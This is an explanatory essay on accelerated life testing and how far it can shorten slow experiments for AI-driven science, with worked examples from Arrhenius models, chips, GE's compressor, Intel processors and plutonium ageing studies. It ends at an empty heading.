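# How far accelerated testing can shorten slow experiments in AI-driven science

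## How accelerated tests work and why AI forecasts need them

Accelerated testing makes a product or material age or fail sooner than it would in normal use, so that engineers can predict years of behaviour from weeks or months of observation. Manufacturers have relied on it for decades. It also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, many of which depend on how quickly slow experiments can give answers. An AI system might read the literature, form a hypothesis and design an experiment in an afternoon, but if the experiment takes five years, the speed of the thinking hardly matters. It matters even less when experiments must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last, since four five-year experiments then take twenty years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate whether, and by how much, accelerated testing can shorten the wait before early results stop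 reliably predicting later ones.

Engineers have the same problem when they build something durable. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose components must work for 10 or 15 years, though the schedule may leave only eight months to test them. Few components would fail in eight months under use conditions, meaning the temperature, load and surroundings in which they will operate, so the engineers would learn very little. Instead, they change the conditions and use the results to predict how the components will perform under use conditions. This prediction is an extrapolation, because it applies a fitted relationship outside the range of conditions or times in which anyone measured it. Every accelerated test involves extrapolation, and most of the problems with these tests come from it.

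### Four ways to learn early

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. A certain washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years in a household that runs 8 loads a week, which comes to about 5,000 loads. A laboratory that runs 16 loads a day reaches 5,000 in roughly 10 months by cutting out idle time. This works as long as wear depends only on the number of loads, and Escobar and Meeker list several ways in which that assumption fails. A toaster that never cools between slices runs hotter than one in a kitchen. Some copier parts last for more pages when the machine prints faster. Other products deteriorate while idle, and Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time as one of the pitfalls of such tests. Because no machine can run more than 24 hours a day, the method also can't shorten the test of a cable that already carries current around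 the clock.

For a cable, engineers can instead apply more heat, voltage, humidity or pressure than it will meet in service. The makers of a new mica-based insulation for generators designed it for 120 volts per millimetre and tested it at 170 to 220. In the curve that fitted their results, life fell with roughly the ninth power of the voltage, so testing at 170 volts per millimetre instead of 120 would shorten life by a factor of about 23. That factor would be 11 with a seventh power and 46 with an eleventh. Even at 170 volts per millimetre, none of the 15 test pieces had failed when the engineers stopped after 6,480 hours, about nine months.

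Even if nothing fails during a test, researchers may be able to measure an early indicator, which is a quantity measured soon and used to predict a later outcome (in medicine, a surrogate endpoint). LED lamps tend to fade gradually, so fading can serve as an early indicator of their lifetime. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016) ran 200 LED bulbs continuously at 45 °C and tracked their light output, initially for 7,000 hours. The standard test for LED components lasts at least 6,000 hours, far less than the lifetimes most makers claim, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SSL Postings*. A companion method, TM-21, extends the fading curve past the end of the data, but only to six times the length of the test. The longest life a maker can report from 6,000 hours of measurement is therefore "more than 36,000 hours", in the notation set out in LEDs Magazine's *The elusive life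 of LEDs*.

The last way is to build a small-scale proxy, a cheaper experiment whose result predicts that of a large one. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, which dates from 1957, covers an acre and a half of a warehouse in Sausalito and runs through a tidal ebb and flow in 14 minutes, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model* page. The Northern California Geological Society, in *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*, gives the scale as 1:1,000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically, with tides at 100 times their natural speed. This speedup follows from the scales, because a long wave in shallow water travels at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth. In the model, the wave moves a tenth as fast over a thousandth of the distance, so it arrives in a hundredth of the time. Few accelerated tests have a speedup that can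 be derived so cleanly beforehand. The drawback is that the model differs physically from the bay, with channels ten times too deep for their width.

### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the time to failure under use conditions divided by the time to failure in the test. For the washing-machine bearing it is 14, because the laboratory runs 112 loads a week and the household runs 8.

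A single number of this kind has to cover more than the average unit. A hundred supposedly identical parts fail at a hundred different times, and a manufacturer often cares most about the earliest. The usual assumption is the scale-accelerated model, in which the test divides every failure time by the same number:

T(test) = T(use) / AF

Here T is the time at which a given fraction of the units has failed, and AF is the acceleration factor. If AF is 20 and 1 per cent of the units fail within 100 hours of testing, then 1 per cent will fail within 2,000 hours of use. If half fail within 1,000 hours of testing, half will fail within 20,000 hours of use, because the test divides every failure time by the same factor.

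The acceleration factor is not always the same for every failure. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress, so early and late failures have different acceleration factors. An engineer who assumes that lifetimes vary as little in normal use as in the test will expect the first parts to last longer than they do. Engineers can check for this problem by testing at two or three stress levels and comparing the shapes of the failure curves, but the check covers only the levels they tested. Escobar and Meeker warn that accelerated data usually contain no useful information about whether the model is wrong near use conditions, where the prediction has to hold.

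### Heat and the Arrhenius formula

Heat is one of the most common accelerators, and the standard formula for its effect goes back to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius in 1889:

rate = γ₀ × exp(−Eₐ / kT)

The rate is the speed of the reaction that does the damage. T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. The constant k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, which converts a temperature into an energy. Eₐ is the activation energy, the number that says how strongly the process speeds up with temperature. In a simple one-step reaction it is the energy that molecules need before they can react at all; in a messier process it is just the value that makes the formula fit, and Escobar and Meeker prefer to call it a "quasi-activation energy". Finally, γ₀ is a constant of the material that sets the overall pace. It cancels when one divides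 the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the use temperature, which gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

A thermometer supplies everything on the right-hand side except Eₐ.

Escobar and Meeker work through an example of an adhesive-bonded electrical component designed for use at 50 °C. A life test is planned at 120 °C. Experience with the product puts its activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts (eV).

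| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours stand for at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | about 1.5 years |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | about 2.8 years |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | about 5.3 years |

Every row describes the same test, six weeks in the same oven. Those six weeks could represent anywhere from a year and a half to more than five years of service, depending on a number that can't be measured by testing at only one temperature.

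Because the activation energy sits in an exponent, an error in it changes the predicted lifetime more as the oven gets hotter. *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026), a review of plastics and rubbers in nuclear power plants, gives the example of a material that survives 28 days at 140 °C. Its predicted lifetime at 50 °C is 50 years if the activation energy is 80 kilojoules per mole (about 0.83 eV), but 1,280 years if it is 120 kilojoules per mole (about 1.24 eV).

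Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and plotting the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/T. If the formula holds, the points fall on a straight line whose slope gives Eₐ. One standard for nuclear-plant cables calls for at least three temperatures, 10 °C or more apart, with a lifetime above 5,000 hours at the lowest. But a straight line through a few high-temperature points is weak evidence about what happens at room temperature. Gillen, Celina and Bernstein (2005), in *Recent Results Indicative of Non-Arrhenius Behavior*, observed that typical data span only a factor of about 20 in time, and that almost any data look straight over so short a range. They had little confidence, for example, in a line for a rubber O-ring that extrapolated to a life of 55,000 years.

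### When two reactions compete

Gillen and colleagues, who worked on polymers at Sandia National Laboratories, used an egg to illustrate the underlying difficulty. After 30 days, an egg is rotten if kept at 25 °C but has become a chick if kept at 40 °C, and five minutes at 100 °C hard-boils it. No acceleration factor can convert one of these outcomes into another, because a different process dominates at each temperature.

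The same thing can happen less visibly inside a material. Suppose two reactions weaken the adhesive bond described above, one with an activation energy of 0.4 eV and the other with 0.6 eV. A thousand hours at 120 °C then produces as much of the first reaction as 1.5 years at 50 °C, and as much of the second as 5.3 years. A bond kept at 50 °C never reaches that combination, so the test doesn't correspond to any single number of years. Escobar and Meeker show this formally by writing the damage as a sum of two terms, each with its own acceleration factor. The scale-accelerated model holds only if the two factors are equal at every temperature.

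The resulting error tends to make the predicted life too long. Heat speeds up the reaction with the higher activation energy more, so that reaction dominates in the oven and the engineer measures a steep slope. As the temperature falls towards room temperature, that reaction slows drastically and the less temperature-sensitive one takes over. An engineer who extends the steep slope misses this change and overestimates the life. Celina, Gillen and Assink, in *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction*, reviewed the evidence for such bends in polymers and treated them as the result of two competing processes.

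Gillen and colleagues could measure the extrapolation error for one neoprene rubber because they had rare samples that had aged for 19 to 23 years at 24 °C. Such real-time data, from things that aged at normal speed under use conditions, are the only direct check on an extrapolation. Between 70 and 121 °C, the neoprene followed the Arrhenius formula well, with an activation energy of 89 kilojoules per mole. At that activation energy, a day at 70 °C should age the rubber as much as about 125 days at 24 °C, but in the old samples the figure was 48. Life at room temperature was therefore about 60 per cent shorter than the hot tests implied.

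For other rubbers the group used very sensitive measurements of oxygen uptake, which can detect ageing even at room temperature. By that measure, the life of a polyurethane was about 85 per cent shorter than extrapolated, and that of a butyl seal about 82 per cent shorter. Nitrile rubber kept the same activation energy down to 23 °C, so the simple extrapolation was right. Jacobson and Celina report that nobody has found a link between the type of material and the shape of its curve, and that changing one additive can turn a straight line, like nitrile's, into a bent one.

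Sometimes the competing process would never occur in normal use. In an LED test that Escobar and Meeker describe, the harshest run, at 130 °C and 40 milliamps, caused a new kind of failure. The engineers at first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of life at 20 °C. Heat also speeds up some processes much less than others. Oxygen diffuses into a hot plastic only somewhat faster than into a cool one, but the reactions that consume it run much faster. The surface may then use up the oxygen before it reaches the interior, so the sample ages from the outside in, whereas a part in service would age evenly throughout.

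### Predicting a lifetime and finding a weakness

Some accelerated tests show how a product fails but don't predict how long it will last. In a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, engineers subject a few units to severe conditions, such as vibration and rapid temperature swings, until they break. The engineers then look for the cause. If the same failure could happen in normal use, they change the design or the manufacturing process.

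To predict a lifetime, engineers have to know the failure mechanism (the physical, chemical or biological process that ends in failure) and how it responds to the stress they apply. They can find a weakness just by breaking something and understanding why it broke, which makes HALT quick. But HALT can also mislead them. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred outside the test chamber.

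Meeker and colleagues include predicting life from a HALT in their list of pitfalls. Thomas, in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, describes the extreme version, in which engineers expose a handful of units, often from a pre-production batch, to one very high stress. If none fails, someone claims to have demonstrated a certain reliability in normal use. That claim depends on an assumed relationship between stress and the probability of failure, which a test at a single stress can't establish. A week of harsh testing can be enough to show that a design has a flaw, but it is much harder to show in a week that a design will last twenty years. Claims about faster research should specify whether they refer to finding flaws or to showing how long a design will last.

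### Evans's rule of ten

In a 1991 comment in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*, quoted by Escobar and Meeker, R. A. Evans wrote that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". He had argued in 1977 that urgency does not justify an accelerated test. Such a test may give a worthless answer even when it is the only way to get one in time.

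No theory singles out the number ten, but the Arrhenius formula gives a reason to trust larger factors less. Suppose the true activation energy could be 20 per cent higher or lower than the engineer's estimate. A nominal factor of 10 could then be anywhere from about 6 to 16, which many designers could accept. A nominal factor of 250 could be anywhere from about 80 to 750, and a factor of 1,000 anywhere from about 250 to 4,000. Even these ranges assume that the formula is correct and that no second reaction interferes.

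Engineers still routinely use factors well above ten. One of Escobar and Meeker's own worked examples, for a failure in the metal layers of an electronic device, has a factor of 491. Swedish nuclear plants allow factors up to 250 when they age polymer components, or more if supporting studies justify it. Jacobson and Celina suggest no more than 100, at which six months in an oven simulate 50 years in a power plant.

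The rubbers don't fit the rule neatly either. Nitrile rubber took up oxygen about 725 times as fast at 96 °C as at 23 °C. This factor is real, because Gillen and colleagues measured the uptake at both temperatures and at several in between. The accelerated test of neoprene went wrong at a much smaller factor. So it seems better to read Evans's ten as a rule of thumb for how much acceleration to believe before anyone has checked it against slower data. We can test the rule on electronics, plutonium, steel, solar panels, batteries and medicines.

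## Electronics and appliances: weeks of heat standing in for years of use

Chipmakers have one of the longest and best records with accelerated tests. Before a new chip goes on sale, they usually give it a high-temperature operating-life test, in which they run a sample of chips in an oven for weeks and count the failures. They commonly test 231 chips, 77 from each of three production batches, at 125 °C for 1,000 hours. The design passes if none fails.

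The Arrhenius formula converts those six weeks into years of use. For a chip that will run at 55 °C, with a typical activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours represent nearly nine years. Some chips may fail in that time even if none fail in the test. If 1.3 per cent of all the chips were going to fail, a sample of 231 would show no failures about one time in twenty.

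An oven also speeds up only the processes that respond to heat. Solder joints crack mainly because a device expands and contracts as it switches on and off. A steady 125 °C does little to imitate that, so engineers test solder by swinging the temperature up and down. The number of swings a part survives falls as a power of the swing's size. Escobar and Meeker cite exponents of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around a chip, so doubling the swing divides the number survived by about 4 for those metals and about 32 for the plastic. Chipmakers therefore run a set of tests, each aimed at a different failure mechanism.

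### Adding current and humidity

The current in a chip's thin aluminium wiring pushes metal atoms along with it. Over the years the atoms pile up in some places and leave gaps in others, until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour. Engineers call this electromigration, and they predict it with an equation that J. R. Black published in 1969:

life = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. A is a constant for the wire, and n, often about 2, describes how strongly the current affects the wire's life. The last term is the inverse of the Arrhenius formula, because a faster reaction means a shorter life.

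If n is 2, doubling the current divides the life by 4, so engineers can test at a lower temperature. Suppose a wire normally runs at 90 °C, its activation energy is 1.2 eV and the engineers want an acceleration factor of 100. With heat alone, they would have to test at about 140 °C. If they also double the current, they need a factor of only 25 from heat, which they can get at 123 °C.

Peck's relationship does the same for moisture, which corrodes the metal inside a plastic package. D. S. Peck used it in 1986 to study failures in epoxy packaging:

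life = A × RH⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

RH is the relative humidity, and n is often about 3. When n is 3, a part lasts 9.6 times as long at 40 per cent humidity as at 85 per cent at the same temperature.

Both formulas assume that the two stresses act independently, so that doubling the current, for example, has the same effect in a cool wire as in a hot one. The form of the humidity term is also open to question. D. J. Klinger suggested replacing RH with RH/(1 − RH), based on a simple model of corrosion. Suppose engineers test at 75 and 85 per cent humidity and find that Peck's formula fits with an exponent of 3. It then predicts that the part will last 9.6 times as long at 40 per cent as at 85 per cent. Klinger's version can fit the same two results just as well, but it predicts only 3.5 times as long. To choose between them, the engineers need slower tests at lower humidity, or records from parts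 in service.

### What 165 devices could show

One well-known set of results, which J. H. Hooper and S. J. Amster analysed in 1990, comes from an electronic component identified only as Device-A. Engineers tested 165 devices for up to 5,000 hours to find out whether the component would meet its failure-rate target at 10 °C through 10,000 hours (about 14 months) and 30,000 hours (about three and a half years).

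| Temperature | Devices tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The 10 °C run is the only one under use conditions, but it provides very little information. Thirty devices could easily all survive even if the true failure rate over 5,000 hours were 5 per cent, and the run provides no data on later failures. Reliability in use therefore has to be estimated from the hotter runs.

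A rough calculation starts from the 10 per cent that failed at 40 °C and assumes an activation energy of 0.6 eV. It also assumes that the lifetimes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The calculation predicts about 10 failures among the 20 devices at 60 °C and 13 among the 15 at 80 °C. The actual numbers were 9 and 14, so the model works reasonably well between 40 and 80 °C. Extending it to 10 °C gives the middle row below, and the other rows show how much the answer depends on the activation energy.

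| Activation energy | Failed by 10,000 hours at 10 °C | Failed by 30,000 hours at 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.6 eV | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.7 eV | 0.04% | 1% |

The forecast for 10,000 hours is reassuring in every row. For 30,000 hours it ranges from 1 to 7 per cent, and that difference might decide whether the device meets its target. All six figures depend on the assumption that the same mechanism dominates at 10 °C, and the test of 30 cold devices could have revealed only a large error in that assumption.

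The design of the experiment helps, though. The engineers tested 100 of the 165 devices at 40 °C, where so few would fail that they needed a large sample to see any failures. Meeker and colleagues list splitting the units equally between stress levels as one of the pitfalls of accelerated testing. With an activation energy of 0.6 eV, the step from 40 °C to 10 °C has an acceleration factor of about 10, right at Evans's rule of thumb. If the engineers had tested only at 80 °C, they would have relied on a factor of about 130.

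### When the harshest test misleads

The LED study in the previous section shows what can go wrong at the highest test temperatures. The engineers tested LEDs at two currents and six temperatures to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. They counted an LED as failed when its light output fell to 60 per cent of its initial value, but none faded that far during the test. So they plotted each LED's fading against the square root of time, which made the curve roughly straight, and extended the line until it reached 60 per cent. They then treated the projected times as real failure times. The final prediction therefore extrapolated twice, first to later times and then to milder conditions.

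The new kind of failure at 130 °C and 40 milliamps spoiled the first version of this prediction. Escobar and Meeker also describe an analysis of related data in which the analysts added a term that let the effect of the current vary with the temperature. The formula then fitted the harshest tests better, but outside the range of the data the fitted curve reversed direction and implied something impossible, that LEDs would fail sooner in gentle use than they had in the oven.

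The engineers got a sensible estimate for the LEDs after they dropped the 130 °C, 40 milliamp results and used a simpler formula without the extra term. They were justified in discarding data, which is usually bad practice, because they had established that those LEDs were failing in a different way. Researchers who tested a plastic insulation for electromagnets at five voltages also dropped the results from the highest voltage. Those results didn't fit with the other four, probably because heat built up in the material. In both cases, the researchers had milder tests to compare with the harshest one, which would have looked consistent on its own.

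### Disk drives in service

Makers of disk drives used to advertise a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 hours (about 114 years) or more. Nobody had run a disk for that long, and eWeek explained that the makers extrapolated the figure from much shorter measurements. A mean of 1,000,000 hours implies that about 9 out of 1,000 disks running all year should fail.

*Disk Failures in the Real World* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared datasheet failure rates with replacement records for about 100,000 disks at supercomputing centres and internet companies. The datasheets implied that at most 0.88 per cent of the disks would fail each year, but customers commonly replaced 2 to 4 per cent a year, and as many as 13 per cent on some systems. Google researchers presented a study of a similar number of disks at the same conference and, according to Network Computing, also found failure rates well above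 the datasheet figure.

Part of the gap may come from customers and makers counting failures differently. A customer replaces a disk that seems to be causing trouble, and the maker might later test it and find nothing wrong. Schroeder and Gibson also found that replacements were correlated over time, whereas a simple failure-rate calculation treats each failure as independent and equally likely at any moment. This correlation matters to anyone who relies on two disks not failing together.

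These disks are about two decades old, so the percentages are out of date. They still give a sense of how accurate a mature industry's extrapolations were for a mass-produced product. The extrapolations were usually wrong by a factor of two to five, and by about fifteen on the worst systems.

### General Electric's refrigerator compressor

In the 1980s General Electric (GE) designed a new rotary compressor, the pump that circulates the coolant in a refrigerator. *Cold Competition* (Magaziner and Patinkin, 1989) described it as cheaper to make than a Japanese rival's, but with tighter tolerances than anyone had achieved in mass production. According to a textbook chapter by Priest and Sanchez, it also needed powder-metal parts, which GE had never made before, and managers wanted it quickly.

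The Wall Street Journal reported in May 1990 that GE technicians had run prototypes of the compressor at high temperature and pressure for about two months, which was meant to simulate five years of use. None broke down, but when technicians opened some of them, they saw discoloured motor windings and worn bearing surfaces. After the compressors began to fail in customers' homes, GE replaced more than a million of them and took a $450 million charge in 1988. By January 1994 all GE refrigerators had switched to piston compressors, according to an answer on Best Buy's website.

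The test applied heat and pressure for two months, and the engineers assumed this would speed up wear by a factor of 30. Nobody had shown that it would do so for years of slow wear in parts that were new to the company. Running the compressor more often would have helped little, because it already runs for much of the day. The worn bearings were an early indicator, but the engineers counted breakdowns, and there were none. If they had measured the wear and projected it forward, as the LED engineers did with fading, they might have seen the problem before the launch.

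Engineers have since run more informative tests on compressors. Woo, Pecht and O'Neal (2009), in *Reliability Design and Case Study of a Refrigerator Compressor*, studied a newly designed crankshaft and first worked out the loads that a compressor meets in a refrigerator. In their test, compressors locked up and crankshafts wore much as they had in customers' homes, and the engineers used the results to improve the design. They could check that the test caused the right kind of damage because they had compressors that had failed in the field, which GE lacked when it tested its prototypes.

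### Intel's unstable processors

Owners of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors had crashes for about 18 months or more before the company announced a cause in 2024, as Wyciślik-Wilson reported in *Intel finally determines cause of processor instability issues*. Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, traced the fault to part of the clock tree, the circuitry that carries timing signals around the processor. This part aged too quickly under high voltage and temperature. As the damage accumulated, affected processors needed a higher minimum voltage to work correctly.

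Some of the excess voltage came from Intel's own microcode, the low-level software that controls a processor. Intel examined returned processors and found that a microcode algorithm was requesting the wrong voltages, as it reported in *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*. Hannaford listed four ways the problem could arise, including motherboards that supplied more power than Intel recommended and a microcode error that let the top models keep running at high performance when hot. Another was that voltages could rise too far while a processor was idle or doing light work, which is hard to catch because engineers tend to look for faults under heavy load. One of Intel's updates limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts, but only as a preventive measure for processors that were still stable.

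Intel's case differs from GE's because engineers already knew that voltage and heat age a chip. An operating-life test covers the voltages and temperatures that its designers expect, plus some margin. But in customers' computers, the voltage depended on the microcode, the motherboard and the workload, so even a perfect test at the intended voltage would not have predicted the life of the many processors that ran at other voltages. If the circuit's life fell with the ninth power of the voltage, as it did for the generator insulation in the previous section, 10 per cent too much voltage would shorten that life by more than half.

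### Why the method usually works here

Electronics engineers have studied the same few failure mechanisms for decades, and they publish new models and results at an annual conference on reliability physics. In some well-studied areas, they trust an established formula more than a new experiment. Escobar and Meeker quote the statistician Wayne Nelson's view that if the Arrhenius formula doesn't fit results from motor insulation, for example, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship". This is reasonable for a material with a long record, but it would be reckless for a new one.

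A test of metal springs shows how much this experience matters. The engineers stopped testing at 5 million cycles and wanted to know when 10 per cent of the springs would fail under a milder load. One plausible formula gave 900 million cycles and another gave 84 million. The test results favoured the first but couldn't rule out the second. The engineers' experience with the same kind of failure in similar materials also supported the first formula. Without that experience, they would have had a tenfold uncertainty that no further analysis of the same data could remove.

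The industry also makes huge numbers of nearly identical parts, so engineers can spare hundreds for testing. After the launch, customers in effect run a much larger test at normal speed. Some failed parts come back to the maker, who can open them up, identify the mechanism and correct the next test. Intel found its microcode fault this way. This feedback improves later predictions, but it comes only as fast as customers use the parts. An AI system that designs a new version of a familiar chip could draw on decades of this feedback, as long as the new version fails in the same ways as earlier ones. Those records are much less useful for a new mechanism, like the wear in GE's powder-metal parts.

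Engineers who can't risk a mistake don't rely on the prediction alone. The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory in southern China has 25,600 small light sensors, with electronics in sealed steel boxes under water. The observatory should run for 20 years, and it can lose at most 10 per cent of this sensor system in the first six. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (Walker, Ochoa-Ricoux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers adapted a power unit that had already passed the observatory's reliability tests and put eight on each circuit board, although the board needs only four.

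## Plutonium: speeding up radiation damage sixteenfold

The laboratories that look after the plutonium in American nuclear weapons can't learn from customer returns, as electronics makers can. The metal has to keep its size, shape and strength for decades, but nobody had plutonium in any quantity before the 1940s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Weapons Plutonium Aging Gracefully* (2007) describes a $100 million study of how it ages, which the US government began in 1997. The oldest American samples available were about 45 years old, but they were made by a somewhat different process. The oldest directly comparable ones were about 30. The researchers didn't want to simply extrapolate from these samples, because some effects of ageing could appear suddenly.

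### How plutonium damages itself

About one plutonium-239 atom in 30,000 decays each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. Half the metal will remain after 24,000 years, but each decay heavily damages the metal around it. The atom emits a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle, and becomes a uranium atom that recoils the other way. Wolfer's *Radiation Effects in Plutonium* (2000) estimates that the recoiling uranium knocks about 2,290 plutonium atoms out of their places in the crystal, while the helium displaces 265. On average, each atom in the metal loses its place about once every ten years.

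About 90 per cent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within 200 nanoseconds. The rest leave vacancies, which are empty sites in the crystal, and interstitials, which are atoms squeezed between the regular ones. The helium stays in the metal, where it settles in vacancies and forms bubbles.

Researchers feared that the damage might change the metal into a denser and more brittle crystal form. They also feared void swelling, in which vacancies cluster into empty spaces and the metal expands. Void swelling usually begins only after a quiet period, so a metal can look sound for decades beforehand. Wolfer wrote that every metal or alloy studied so far was susceptible at high doses and suitable temperatures. He treated plutonium as a typical metal with the same crystal structure and estimated that it might swell by about 0.1 per cent a year, starting 10 to 100 years after manufacture.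 Martz and Schwartz (2003), in *Plutonium*, reported no void swelling in metal about 40 years old, but said that nobody could predict how long the quiet period would last.

### Adding a faster-decaying isotope

To age the metal faster, the researchers added 7.5 per cent by weight of plutonium-238, an isotope with a half-life of only 87 years. This "spiked" metal accumulates radiation damage 16 times as fast as ordinary plutonium.

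The sixteenfold increase follows from the isotopes' half-lives. A million atoms of ordinary weapons-grade plutonium produce about 41 helium atoms a year. If plutonium-238, about 0.8 per cent of which decays each year, replaces 75,000 of those atoms, it produces about 600 helium atoms a year. The other 925,000 atoms add about 38, which brings the total to roughly 16 times the normal rate. The extra decays do nearly the same kind of damage as the normal ones, since the recoiling uranium atom carries about 92 kiloelectronvolts of energy when it comes from plutonium-238 and 86 when it comes from plutonium-239.

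Radioactive decay runs at the same rate in a warm sample as in a cool one, so calculating the acceleration factor doesn't require an estimate of activation energy, as it does in oven tests. The remaining uncertainty is fairly small. Chung, Choi and colleagues (2006), in *Physical Property Changes in Plutonium from Accelerated Aging using Pu-238 Enrichment*, used an average factor of 17 and noted that it falls as the plutonium-238 decays. About 8 per cent of that isotope decays in 11 years. Equivalent ages are therefore approximate, but far less so than for the adhesive bond described earlier.

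Spiking does not speed up every change in plutonium. It does not speed up corrosion, for example, or the decay of the small amount of plutonium-241 in ordinary weapons plutonium, which turns into americium with a half-life of 14.4 years. A spiked sample reaches an equivalent age of 80 years in about five years, when only a fifth of its plutonium-241 has decayed, compared with nearly all of it in metal that is really 80 years old. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), a review by the independent JASON panel of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that researchers could calculate such changes in composition with confidence.

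### Matching repair to damage

The vacancies and interstitials that survive the first instant can still move through the crystal, and some of them meet and cancel out. If damage accumulated 16 times as fast but this slower repair continued at its usual rate, spiked metal would contain more unrepaired defects than natural metal with the same total damage. The researchers therefore kept the spiked samples slightly warmer to speed up the repair.

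The right temperature is much harder to find than the right amount of plutonium-238, because repair involves several processes that may respond differently to heat. Suppose one had an activation energy of 0.5 eV and another 1 eV. To run 16 times as fast as at 25 °C, the first would need about 75 °C and the second about 48 °C, so no single temperature would speed up both sixteenfold. Chung, Saw and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Density Changes in Plutonium Observed from Accelerated Aging*, measured changes in length at 35 °C and stored their density samples at 50 °C. Hemley and colleagues wrote only that the different temperatures were meant "to try to match" the repair.

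A mismatch would matter most for void swelling. Experiments on other metals had shown that the rate of damage affects how long the quiet period before swelling lasts, but not how much the metal swells for a given dose once swelling is under way. Wolfer therefore warned that it was unclear how to translate results from spiked metal to ordinary metal without detailed models. A spiked sample might show the slow changes correctly and still give the wrong date for the start of swelling.

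### What the samples showed

Chung and colleagues measured bars 2 and 3 centimetres long with an instrument that can detect changes of 0.1 micrometres. They used two lengths to distinguish real swelling from oxidation, since a layer of oxide on the surface would lengthen the shorter bar by a larger percentage. The results fitted a simple formula:

ΔL/L = A × [1 − exp(−Bt)] + Ct

ΔL/L is the fractional change in length, t is the equivalent age in years, and A, B and C are constants fitted to the data. The first term describes expansion from damage to the crystal, which levels off within about three years. The second describes the steady build-up of helium. The change in volume is about three times the change in length, and was 0.15 to 0.17 per cent after 60 equivalent years.

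The formula overestimated expansion at greater ages. Extended from the first 45 equivalent years to nearly 200, the fit predicts an expansion of roughly 0.35 to 0.45 per cent. *Effects of self-irradiation in plutonium alloys* (Chung, Lema and Allen, 2015) reports that the expansion seemed to have levelled off below 0.25 per cent by that age. The error was harmless because the metal swelled less than predicted, but it shows that a smooth curve can fit early data very well and still be wrong about later ages.

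The researchers also measured density by weighing samples in a liquid. Spiked metal gives off enough heat to stir the liquid, so they let each sample settle overnight and then corrected the result. Density fell quickly at first and then slowly, in "reasonable agreement" with unspiked metal of various ages. The spiked metal also became stronger and more brittle. *Evolution of Static Physical Properties in Plutonium by Self-irradiation Damage* (2011) reported that the strengthening might stop after 70 equivalent years, but in the 2015 tests strength was still rising gradually.

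Electron microscopy showed that the helium bubbles were spread evenly through the metal. They stopped growing at 1 to 2 nanometres across, and further helium formed more bubbles instead of larger ones. None of the samples showed void swelling.

*Plutonium at 150 years* (Heller, 2012) reports that the study also included natural samples between 15 and 44 years old. Direct comparison confirmed that natural and spiked metal both strengthen with age. Hemley and colleagues more cautiously described the similarities between the two as qualitative. Even so, this is a much better check than most accelerated tests get. The factor of 16 is above Evans's rule of ten, but the researchers could calculate it in advance from a known rate of decay, and they had decades-old metal to compare with the results.

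That comparison could not rule out void swelling at later ages. In metals that swell, an interstitial expands the crystal by more than a vacancy shrinks it, and voids can relieve the resulting strain. But calculations for this form of plutonium gave the opposite result, so Hemley and colleagues thought it might never swell in this way. Wolfer had used values from other metals in his earlier estimate because there were no reliable ones for plutonium yet, and he had said a realistic forecast would need them.

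### From 85 years to 150

Before the study, the estimated lifetime of the plutonium components was 45 to 60 years, according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for them, announced the laboratories' estimate of at least 85 years for most components in a press release, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability*. The JASON panel put the minimum for most types above 100 years.

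Both figures went beyond the test data, since the spiked samples in the study had reached an equivalent age of 65 years. Hemley and colleagues recommended ageing them past a century so that later estimates could be interpolated between measurements. By 2012 the oldest spiked samples had reached 150 equivalent years in about 11 real years, with no alarming changes. The natural samples were 50 years old by then.

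This did not mean that the components themselves would last 150 years. In *Los Alamos Talking points*, a response to a watchdog group that had welcomed the result, Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that the tests used small samples. The tests gave confidence about void swelling and the stability of the crystal, but did not cover other ageing effects or other alloys. Pat Allen, who led Livermore's study, also wanted to keep testing in case there was a "cliff", an age at which the metal's properties would suddenly get much worse.

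### Changes found after 2010

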